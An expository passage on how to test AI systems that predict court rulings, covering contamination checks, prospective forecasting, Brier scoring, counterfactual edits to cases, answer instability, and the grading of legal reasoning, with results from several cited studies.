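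The most direct check is to use cases decided after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, since that text cannot include the rulings. The tester needs the cutoff of the exact version tested, because a developer may release an update trained on newer text under a similar name. Test sets also go out of date. Cases from early 2026 may be suitable for testing one model but appear in its successor's training text.

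A drop in score on cases from after the cutoff may be due to changes in the cases as well as to the model's reliance on memory. At the European Court in 2020, for example, violations made up a much larger share of the test set than before.

If only older cases are available, a tester can hide the names. Demir (2026) did this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five statements describes that case's holding, the legal point it decided. The task is to match authorities to arguments, not to predict who wins, but the same checks would work for verdicts.

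Demir took 406 passages and tested ten models on four versions of each. These are the results for three of the models, with random guessing at 20%:

| Version of the passage | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.7% | 78.1% | 70.7% |
| Invented names and citations | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Citation of the earlier case removed | 83.5% | 75.6% | 68.2% |
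| Only the citation shown | 74.4% | 50.0% | 34.7% |

Gemini picked the right holding in almost three out of four cases when given only a citation, so it must have learned a good deal of case law. Yet replacing the names lowered the ten models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. Demir concludes that models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on recognising the case.

The second half of that conclusion needs some care because the rewritten passages kept most of the original wording, so a model that had seen the opinion might recognise it without the names. Demir accepts that the test cannot rule this out. Memory and the passage may also each provide enough information on its own, so that removing one barely changes the score, as happened with the revealing phrases in the employment tribunal claims.

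A citation-only test for verdicts would give the model just the name and number of a case and ask who won. The model's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a simple rule, such as guessing the usual outcome for that type of case, because a name can contain clues that help even a model that has never read about the case. "Hargress v. Social Security Administration" is a benefits appeal, and a model that guesses Hargress lost may be relying only on the fact that such appeals usually fail.

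Changing the facts is a tougher test, because the remembered answer may now be wrong. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on a public set of short tax cases. They first asked the models to pick the original wording of a case from close paraphrases. Then they changed the numbers in the cases, in the tax rules or in both, and asked whether a statement about the tax was correct, supplying the rules with each question.

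| Model | Quiz score, adjusted for guessing | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60% | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47% | 97% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Most of the models that had scored 95–99% on the original questions fell to about 85% when either the cases or the rules changed. GPT-4o, which did worst on the quiz, did not drop. Paraphrasing the cases made little difference on questions that needed no arithmetic, so new wording alone does not seem to explain the drop. When the models only translated the facts into a formal language and a separate program applied the rules, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96–98% on every altered version, so the altered cases were not too confusing to understand.

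Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the reported scores. The drops support this, but the quiz scores do not predict them well. Claude Opus 4 did better on the quiz than GPT-5.1, but its score fell much less when both the cases and the rules changed. The drops may have other causes. A model may have applied real tax rates it knew instead of the altered ones, which is a serious mistake but does not come from remembering the test. The false statements in the altered cases were also off by only 1–5%, which may have made them harder to reject.

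Altered and newly written cases work well for tax because a program can calculate the right answer. If a tester changes the date a tenant moved out in a lawsuit, lawyers can say what the result should be, but no court has ruled on the altered case, so there is no recorded outcome to predict.

### Recording forecasts before the ruling

The strongest design is a prospective test, in which the tester collects forecasts while the cases are still pending. The rulings cannot be in the training text or the search results. The steps are simple, but their order matters:

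1. Define which court, types of case and dates the test covers, so that nobody can leave out awkward cases later.
2. Record a probability for each case, along with the model version and the documents it used. Deposit the file with an outsider or publish it with a date.
3. Fix the scoring rule, the baseline and the treatment of settled cases.
4. Wait for the rulings and report the score for every forecast.

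JURI SAYS, a forecasting website built by Medvedeva and colleagues, comes close to this kind of test. Each month it downloads the newest documents, trains a new model on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's decisions from the Court's early case summaries, giving a probability for each case. Their 75% accuracy figure comes from this procedure.

However, the public record is a monthly backtest. According to COHUBICOL's review of JURI SAYS, the site publishes a prediction only after the judgment is out and shows none for pending cases, although its method would allow it to. Visitors have to trust that the program made its predictions without using the judgments it had just downloaded. The design makes this credible, but publishing predictions before the judgments would prove it. The review lists the site as available but is based on research from October 2021, so anyone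 citing the record should check when the site last added a case.

The review also notes that monthly accuracy varies widely. The small number of cases each month would cause much of this variation even if the system never changed. The Court delivered judgment in 762 cases in 2020, or about 64 a month. On 64 cases, a system with a long-run accuracy of 70% would typically score between 59% and 81%, so a single good month is very weak evidence of high long-run accuracy.

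Because of the monthly retraining, each prediction also comes from a model trained on rulings up to a month before the decision. The accuracy figure may therefore be too high for an applicant who wants a forecast when the Court first notifies the government, because the ruling may be years away and the 2020 results suggest that accuracy falls when the training cases are older.

### Scoring probabilities

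A probability is more useful than a bare "violation" to someone weighing a settlement, if it is calibrated. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance of a violation should end in one.

Language models can be highly confident in wrong answers. In a pilot for the CaseHOLD study, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence in each answer. When none of the holdings offered was correct and the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

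The Brier score measures the error in a set of probabilities. For each case, take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and no violation as 0. Square the differences and average them. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Here is an example with five cases, compared with a forecaster who always states a base rate of 60%:

| Case | Forecast of a violation | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of "60%" |
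|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Violation | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% | Violation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 70% | No violation | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| D | 40% | Violation | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| E | 20% | No violation | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.188 | 0.240 |

The system's Brier score is 22% lower than the base-rate forecaster's, a difference that accuracy would not have shown. If we count any forecast above 50% as "violation", the system is right in three cases out of five, the same as always answering "violation".

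The score also penalizes false certainty. If the system had given 100% for A, B and C and 0% for D and E, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its Brier score would be 0.40, far worse than the score from always stating the base rate. Always stating the base rate is well calibrated as long as the rate holds, but it does not distinguish strong cases from weak ones, so a tester should report the Brier score as well as calibration. In a real test, the base rate has to come from earlier cases.

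Some papers subtract the Brier score from one and call the result accuracy or performance, which can mislead. Zhang, Chen and Stadie report 0.815 for the Supreme Court task when the model had no search. Always saying "50%" would score 0.75 on this measure, so 0.815 does not mean that 81.5% of the forecasts were right. The Court has reversed in about 72% of cases since 2007. If the same share of petitioners won in this sample, always giving the petitioner a 72% chance would score about 0.80. With only 100 cases, the model's small lead over that rule could be luck.

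### Delay, settled cases and small samples

The main drawback of a prospective test is the delay, since the developer may replace the model several times before the European Court rules. Testers can keep the procedure fixed instead of the model, recording new forecasts each month with the current version and scoring each version separately. They can also use a court that rules quickly, such as the US Supreme Court, which usually decides within months of hearing argument.

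Even a court that decides cases quickly may not decide enough of them for a test. If a system and a simple rule disagree in a quarter of cases, and the system is right in 60% of those, the system is five percentage points more accurate overall. A test needs about 775 cases to have an 80% chance of finding that lead statistically significant. At around 60 rulings a term, the Supreme Court would take about 13 years to decide that many. The European Court's judgments for 2020 would have been almost enough.

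Some of the pending cases will settle or be withdrawn, and dropping them would bias the sample. It is better to ask the system for the probability of each possible outcome, including settlement and withdrawal, and to score each case by adding up the squared errors for all of them.

The European Court chooses the order of its cases partly by urgency and importance, so the first rulings are not a random sample, and a score based on the first year's decisions may differ from the final one. The tester should set a closing date at the start and publish the number of cases still pending on that day.

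## Testing whether a system can decide a case as well as predict the outcome

A forecasting record shows how well a system predicts what a court will do. Decision competence is the ability to reach a legally sound result and justify it, and a system can be good at either without being good at the other.

A model can predict the outcome of a case just as well without facts that should matter to the decision. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models to predict whether a child in a French custody appeal would live with the mother, the father or both, from a list of facts that a language model had extracted from the rulings. Zambrano then removed the 14 facts about the parents' fitness and behaviour, including child abuse, neglect and addiction. The general model's macro-F1 was 0.79 with these facts and 0.80 without them.

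The model predicted custody decisions just as accurately without information about child abuse, but a judge who ignored abuse would be unfit to decide custody. Abuse is rare in the data (reported for 6.9% of fathers and 2.1% of mothers), and other facts, such as the child's wishes, may partly reflect it. The most useful facts for prediction were each parent's requests and the child's wishes. That makes sense, because French judges may rule only on what the parties request, but these facts help least when a judge has a hard choice to make.

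### How agreement and competence come apart

A system can match a court's rulings by learning the court's writing habits. Zambrano says the French Court of Cassation introduces the appellant's argument with *alors selon le moyen que* when it rejects an appeal and *alors que* when it quashes the decision. A model that learned this difference could score very well without any legal knowledge. Zambrano suspects such clues explain the 98.6% score reported for predicting that court's rulings.

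A system can also predict outcomes by learning who the judge is. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted asylum decisions better than the legal grounds did. When the researchers limited the data to six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the model's F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8% because the decisions depended more heavily on the judge.

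Or the system can just follow the base rate, as a rule that convicts everyone would in China's criminal courts.

A system can also give a sound answer that differs from the ruling. In 2011 a United Nations war crimes tribunal convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes committed by Bosnian Serb forces. Its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. In 2014, in a different case, the Appeals Chamber held that the law did not require specific direction. An accuracy test in 2013 would have marked a system wrong for recommending that the conviction be upheld on that ground.

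### What a judge could do with a prediction

Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Floris Bex and Henry Prakken, *Can predictive justice improve the predictability and consistency of judicial decision-making?* Bex and Prakken argue that when a system predicts a decision, the reasons it gives are more valuable than the prediction itself.

Suppose a program tells a judge at the European Court of Human Rights that a violation is 77% likely. The judge cannot give that number as a reason in the judgment. The judge also cannot tell from the number whether it reflects something in the file or just how often the Court finds violations, or whether the program overlooked a document. At most, the number might prompt a judge who is leaning the other way to reread the file.

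The best reply is that consistent agreement with courts is still evidence of competence. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, give two reasons to expect a good system to agree with courts more often than chance, even in cases that divided the judges. The winning side probably had slightly better arguments, and in a common-law country the ruling becomes part of the law, which makes the same answer more correct in later cases.

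Suppose every case has one right answer and the court finds it 90% of the time. A system that agrees with the court in 60% of cases can be right in at most 70%, and only if it is right every time the court is wrong. A system that agrees in 95% of cases must be right in at least 85%. So low agreement is a good reason to reject a system, and very high agreement is some evidence that its results are right.

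However, this guarantee covers only cases like those in the test, and it doesn't cover the reasons. Many cases that reach a court may also have no single right answer.

### Comparing a system with people who read the same text

Researchers sometimes support a claim that a system is competent by giving people the same input. Watson and colleagues did this with their two law PhD students, who specialised in employment law. The students scored a macro-F1 of about 0.51, against 0.62 for the best model. Watson and colleagues say that all their models beat the students, but they report 0.47 for DeepSeek without solved examples.

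A larger study found that legal training made almost no difference. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) asked 41 final-year students to read the facts of European Court cases about the right to a fair trial and say whether the Court had found a violation in each.

| Participants | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 11 computer science students | 49% | 0.06 |
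| 20 law students with no course on the Court | 53% | 0.12 |
| 10 law students who had studied the Court or its fair-trial cases | 48% | 0.07 |

Violations made up 60% of the cases the students read, so always answering "violation" would have been more accurate than all three groups. Also reading the section on the relevant law raised overall accuracy only from 50% to 52%, which could be chance. Seeing eight solved cases improved the MCC from 0.05 to 0.13 but left accuracy about the same. Students who felt more confident did not do significantly better.

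The study by Mumford and colleagues supports the conclusion that its readers could not classify cases accurately from descriptions of the facts in the time they had. The readers averaged about 44 cases in eight hours, or 11 minutes a case, and none was a judge or a practising lawyer. The study therefore doesn't support the broader conclusion that Mumford and colleagues draw, that such descriptions are not enough for accurate classification whatever the reader's legal background. The word-count model described earlier also beat chance on fair-trial cases, even later ones, so the text of the judgments contains something that predicts the result.

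Beating people at this exercise is weak evidence that a system can decide cases. A lawyer asked to decide a claim would want the full file, not just an 80-word summary. The trained tribunal models had also learned which phrases go with which results, which lawyers are not taught. Watson and colleagues warn against reading their result as evidence of superior legal reasoning. A more useful comparison would give the system and experienced lawyers the full record, then have other lawyers assess both sets of decisions without knowing which were the system's.

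### Changing the law or the defendant

A more direct test changes one thing in a case and compares the answers. The answer should change if the edit matters legally and stay the same otherwise. An and colleagues applied this idea to charge prediction in their deletion test, which removed the sentences about a defendant's conduct or intent.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, applied this test to a full appeal. They reused an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. The participants received the facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and an earlier appeal ruling from a case based on Perišić's. They had to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction.

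The experiment had four versions, which combined two possible earlier rulings with two possible defendants. One ruling said that specific direction was necessary, which favoured reversal, and the other said it was not, which favoured upholding the conviction. One defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and the other mocked the tribunal. The earlier ruling is legally relevant, but according to Spamann and Klöhn, the defendant's character is not.

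Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of that judgment and of the earlier ruling. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Earlier ruling favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
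| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic. GPT-4o and the students were not, but both were more likely to uphold it when the earlier ruling supported doing so. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly.

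When the earlier ruling favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76% of its runs. Changing the earlier ruling shifted GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the students. If we count following the earlier ruling as the right answer, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time and the students 66%. A program that always upheld convictions would be right 50% of the time.

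The judges get about 40% on the same measure, which is a reason to doubt it. The earlier ruling was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. The judges had only an hour, and each version had only about eight judges. Remorse also arguably has some bearing on what a defendant intended.

Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o might be the better judge. They argue that it decided like the students, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. Their argument depends on the professionals having used good judgment when they departed from the law, which the experiment cannot show. Posner and Saran accept that there is no objective standard for who decided better.

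### What happened when the instructions changed

Posner and Saran also varied the instructions to GPT-4o, in effect another test of irrelevant changes. When they asked it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge, it responded more strongly to the earlier ruling. It also became more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of the judges' bias. The law and evidence were the same, so a sound decision-maker's view should not have shifted.

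In another variation, GPT-4o had to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 (72%) for three of the versions and 17 (68%) for the fourth, while the real judges' rate ranged from 40% to 100%. GPT-4o had responded to the law when deciding the case itself, but it was nearly useless at predicting how judges would respond to it.

The researchers repeated the main experiment on newer models, most of them from 2025: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. They also reran GPT-4o twice with different settings. Of the 14 results, including those reruns, 12 were closer to the students' decisions than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, responded to the earlier ruling and not to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout responded to both. At one setting, GPT-4.1 moved in the wrong direction, upholding more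 convictions when the earlier ruling favoured reversal.

Posner and Saran report similar results from a second experiment, in which the task was to decide which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. The models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy, while neither the law nor sympathy had a measurable effect on 61 human judges. Two cases are still a narrow basis for a claim about judging in general.

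Testers can also add a legal source and see whether it helps. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the outcomes of 394 US negligence appeals. Adding the passages on relevant precedents to the facts and procedural history barely improved the scores. GPT-4o and Gemini could rarely summarise a case from its citation, so the models may not have known the cited cases. In the war crimes experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o was given a summary of the earlier ruling. A tester should therefore supply the content of a precedent before concluding that a system cannot apply it.

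### Asking the same question twenty times

In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge from office for deciding a child custody question by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use the case to introduce a simple test in which they ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether the winner changes.

The researchers took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model turned each decision into a five-paragraph question, with three paragraphs on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names. The researchers then put each question 20 times to each of three models, GPT-4o (November 2024 release), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 release) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the settings that should make the answers most consistent.

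| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The paper gives margins of error of about one percentage point for agreement and reports that all three scores differ significantly from chance. Those margins assume that each model's 10,000 answers are independent, but the answers cover only 500 questions, and a model usually gives the same answer when asked the same question again. When calculated by question, the margin is about four points, so none of the three scores is clearly above or below chance.

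This is weak evidence against the models, because the judges themselves had split on every case. The instability is more troubling. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. Someone grading only the reasons might have passed both answers, even though the losing party's defeat would have depended on which run the court used.

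Stability alone does not show that a system is competent, since a program that always picks the first party is perfectly stable. Agreement between models does not show competence either. The three models agreed with one another 70–79% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the courts. This may be because the summaries favoured one side, or because similar training gave the models similar tendencies. A majority vote among the three would not remove a bias they all have.

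Posner and Saran's experiment had the same problem. When they repeated their 100 runs with the same random seeds, which should have reproduced the first answers, 24 decisions changed. If the seeds had no effect, about 20 would have changed. The overall pattern hardly changed, so a study can reliably measure a model's tendencies even though the model's decision in any one case is partly random.

Newer models agree with courts much more often when they can recall the case. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 110 divided US Supreme Court cases, giving them the facts and central question of each. The models' answers matched the majority in 91% of cases on average, with Claude Opus 5 at 97% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95%. Always giving the more frequent answer would have scored 57%. The researchers attribute the high scores mostly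 to recall, since all the cases date from June 2025 or earlier. Scores like these cannot show whether current models decide hard cases better than models from 2024. A tester could find out by rerunning the 500 disguised questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published, or by writing new ones from recent rulings.

### Grading the reasons

If the answer alone is not enough, testers have to grade the reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tried this with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. They collected 30 recent European Court cases on freedom of expression. For each case, the model read the judgment's account of the facts and national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, then wrote an assessment and a decision.

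The Court normally works through four questions in such cases:

1. Did the state interfere with someone's expression?
2. Did the law allow the interference?
3. Did it serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

The researchers tried three sets of instructions. One gave no guidance on the reasoning, one set out the four steps as a legal expert had described them, and one told the model to work out the steps from the Court's guide. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the model's answers with the Court's reasoning in 22 of the cases. They noted whether each step was present, marked its thoroughness from 1 to 5, and also marked each answer for conciseness.

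| Instructions | Steps present | Thoroughness | Agreement with the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. The expert's steps produced the most thorough reasoning but no better predictions. Across the 60 graded answers, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08.

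Raina and colleagues infer that accuracy is a poor stand-in for the quality of reasoning. They are probably right, but this correlation is weak evidence. Nearly all the marks were 4 or 5, only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong, and with 60 answers the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3.

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, in which a prison had withheld printouts sent to a prisoner, shows what the marks were meant to capture. When given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That should have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model continued to the later steps without relying on it. It also gave weight to a Turkish court's finding that Türkiye's Constitutional Court later overturned. The European Court held that the restriction was lawful and proportionate, because staff could not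 reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. However, the Court knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the legal basis, and the model did not have those submissions.

The students marked each step against the Court's assessment, so a sound argument that the Court had not used could lose marks. Grading this way rewards agreement with the Court's reasons, just as scoring predictions rewards agreement with its results. Testers could reduce this problem by hiding the judgment from some graders and mixing in disguised extracts from real judgments and answers containing deliberate legal errors. If the graders miss the errors or give the extracts low marks, their marks are not measuring competence.

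Using language models as graders would be cheaper. Raina and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order as the students. On individual answers, their thoroughness marks correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that such graders are consistent but no substitute for people. However, once the narrow range of marks is taken into account, the students agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, so even an excellent grader's marks would correlate weakly with theirs.

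A system may also give good reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. In one variation, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy for the defendant into account. The earlier ruling then no longer had a measurable effect on its decisions, but GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89% of them. Human judges can do something similar, since none of the 31 mentioned sympathy. Testers should therefore change the cited precedent or fact and check whether the decision changes.

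### How far judges' disagreements limit accuracy

Any comparison with a court's ruling has the problem that another judge might have ruled differently. Zambrano's custody study tried to measure this with 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 French appeal cases. It compared models trained on one judge's rulings with a general model trained on the rulings of many others. If judges all applied the law the same way, the general model should predict each judge's rulings about equally well.

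Thirteen presiding judges had more than 300 rulings each. French law makes it a crime to profile named judges, so Zambrano replaced their names with dictionary words. The abstract contrasts a score of 92.85% for the best judge-specific model with 82.63% for the general one, but these come from different test sets, and the first has only 63 rulings. When both kinds of model were tested on the same judges' rulings, the average macro-F1 scores were closer:

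| Method | Judge's own model | General model | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.7 | 78.8 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector machine | 83.3 | 77.5 | 9 of 13 |

The judge-specific models led by three to six points despite having far less training data, which suggests that judges differ. But the lead may be inflated, because the test rulings appear to have been chosen by child rather than by case, so one child could be in the training set while a sibling was in the test set. That overlap would help a judge's own model but not the general one, which was trained on other judges' cases. Most of the judges also sat in one city, so their models may have picked up local habits or differences between families.

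Disagreement between judges limits how accurate any system can be if it does not know who will decide. Suppose all the judges on a court would agree on 80% of cases but split 60 to 40 on the rest. The best possible forecast would be right in all of the first group and 60% of the second, or 92% overall. If a system scores 98% on that court's cases without knowing the judge, its input probably contains a clue to the result.

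Zambrano's data cannot show the highest accuracy a system could reach in predicting custody decisions, because only one court decided each case. Measuring that limit requires several judges to decide the same file independently. Zambrano calls such experiments impractical because judges tend to take offence, but Spamann and Klöhn persuaded 31 judges to take part in one. In their experiment, the best single prediction for each version of the case would have matched the judges' decisions about 83% of the time. That figure is rough because so few judges decided each version.

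Information about the judge can raise the highest accuracy a system can reach. Zheng and colleagues had their ten models build profiles of US Supreme Court justices from past opinions, covering 14 questions such as whether a justice puts the text of a law before its purpose. The models then predicted how an unnamed justice with a given profile had answered the central question in each case. The test included one justice from each side of each case, so without a profile the models would score exactly 50%. With profiles they averaged 62%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. The models were right about only 41% of the dissenters, perhaps because they had memorized how the Court ruled. Two justices gave opposite answers to the same question in each of these cases, so anyone testing whether a system can decide such a case needs a standard other than agreement with a justice.
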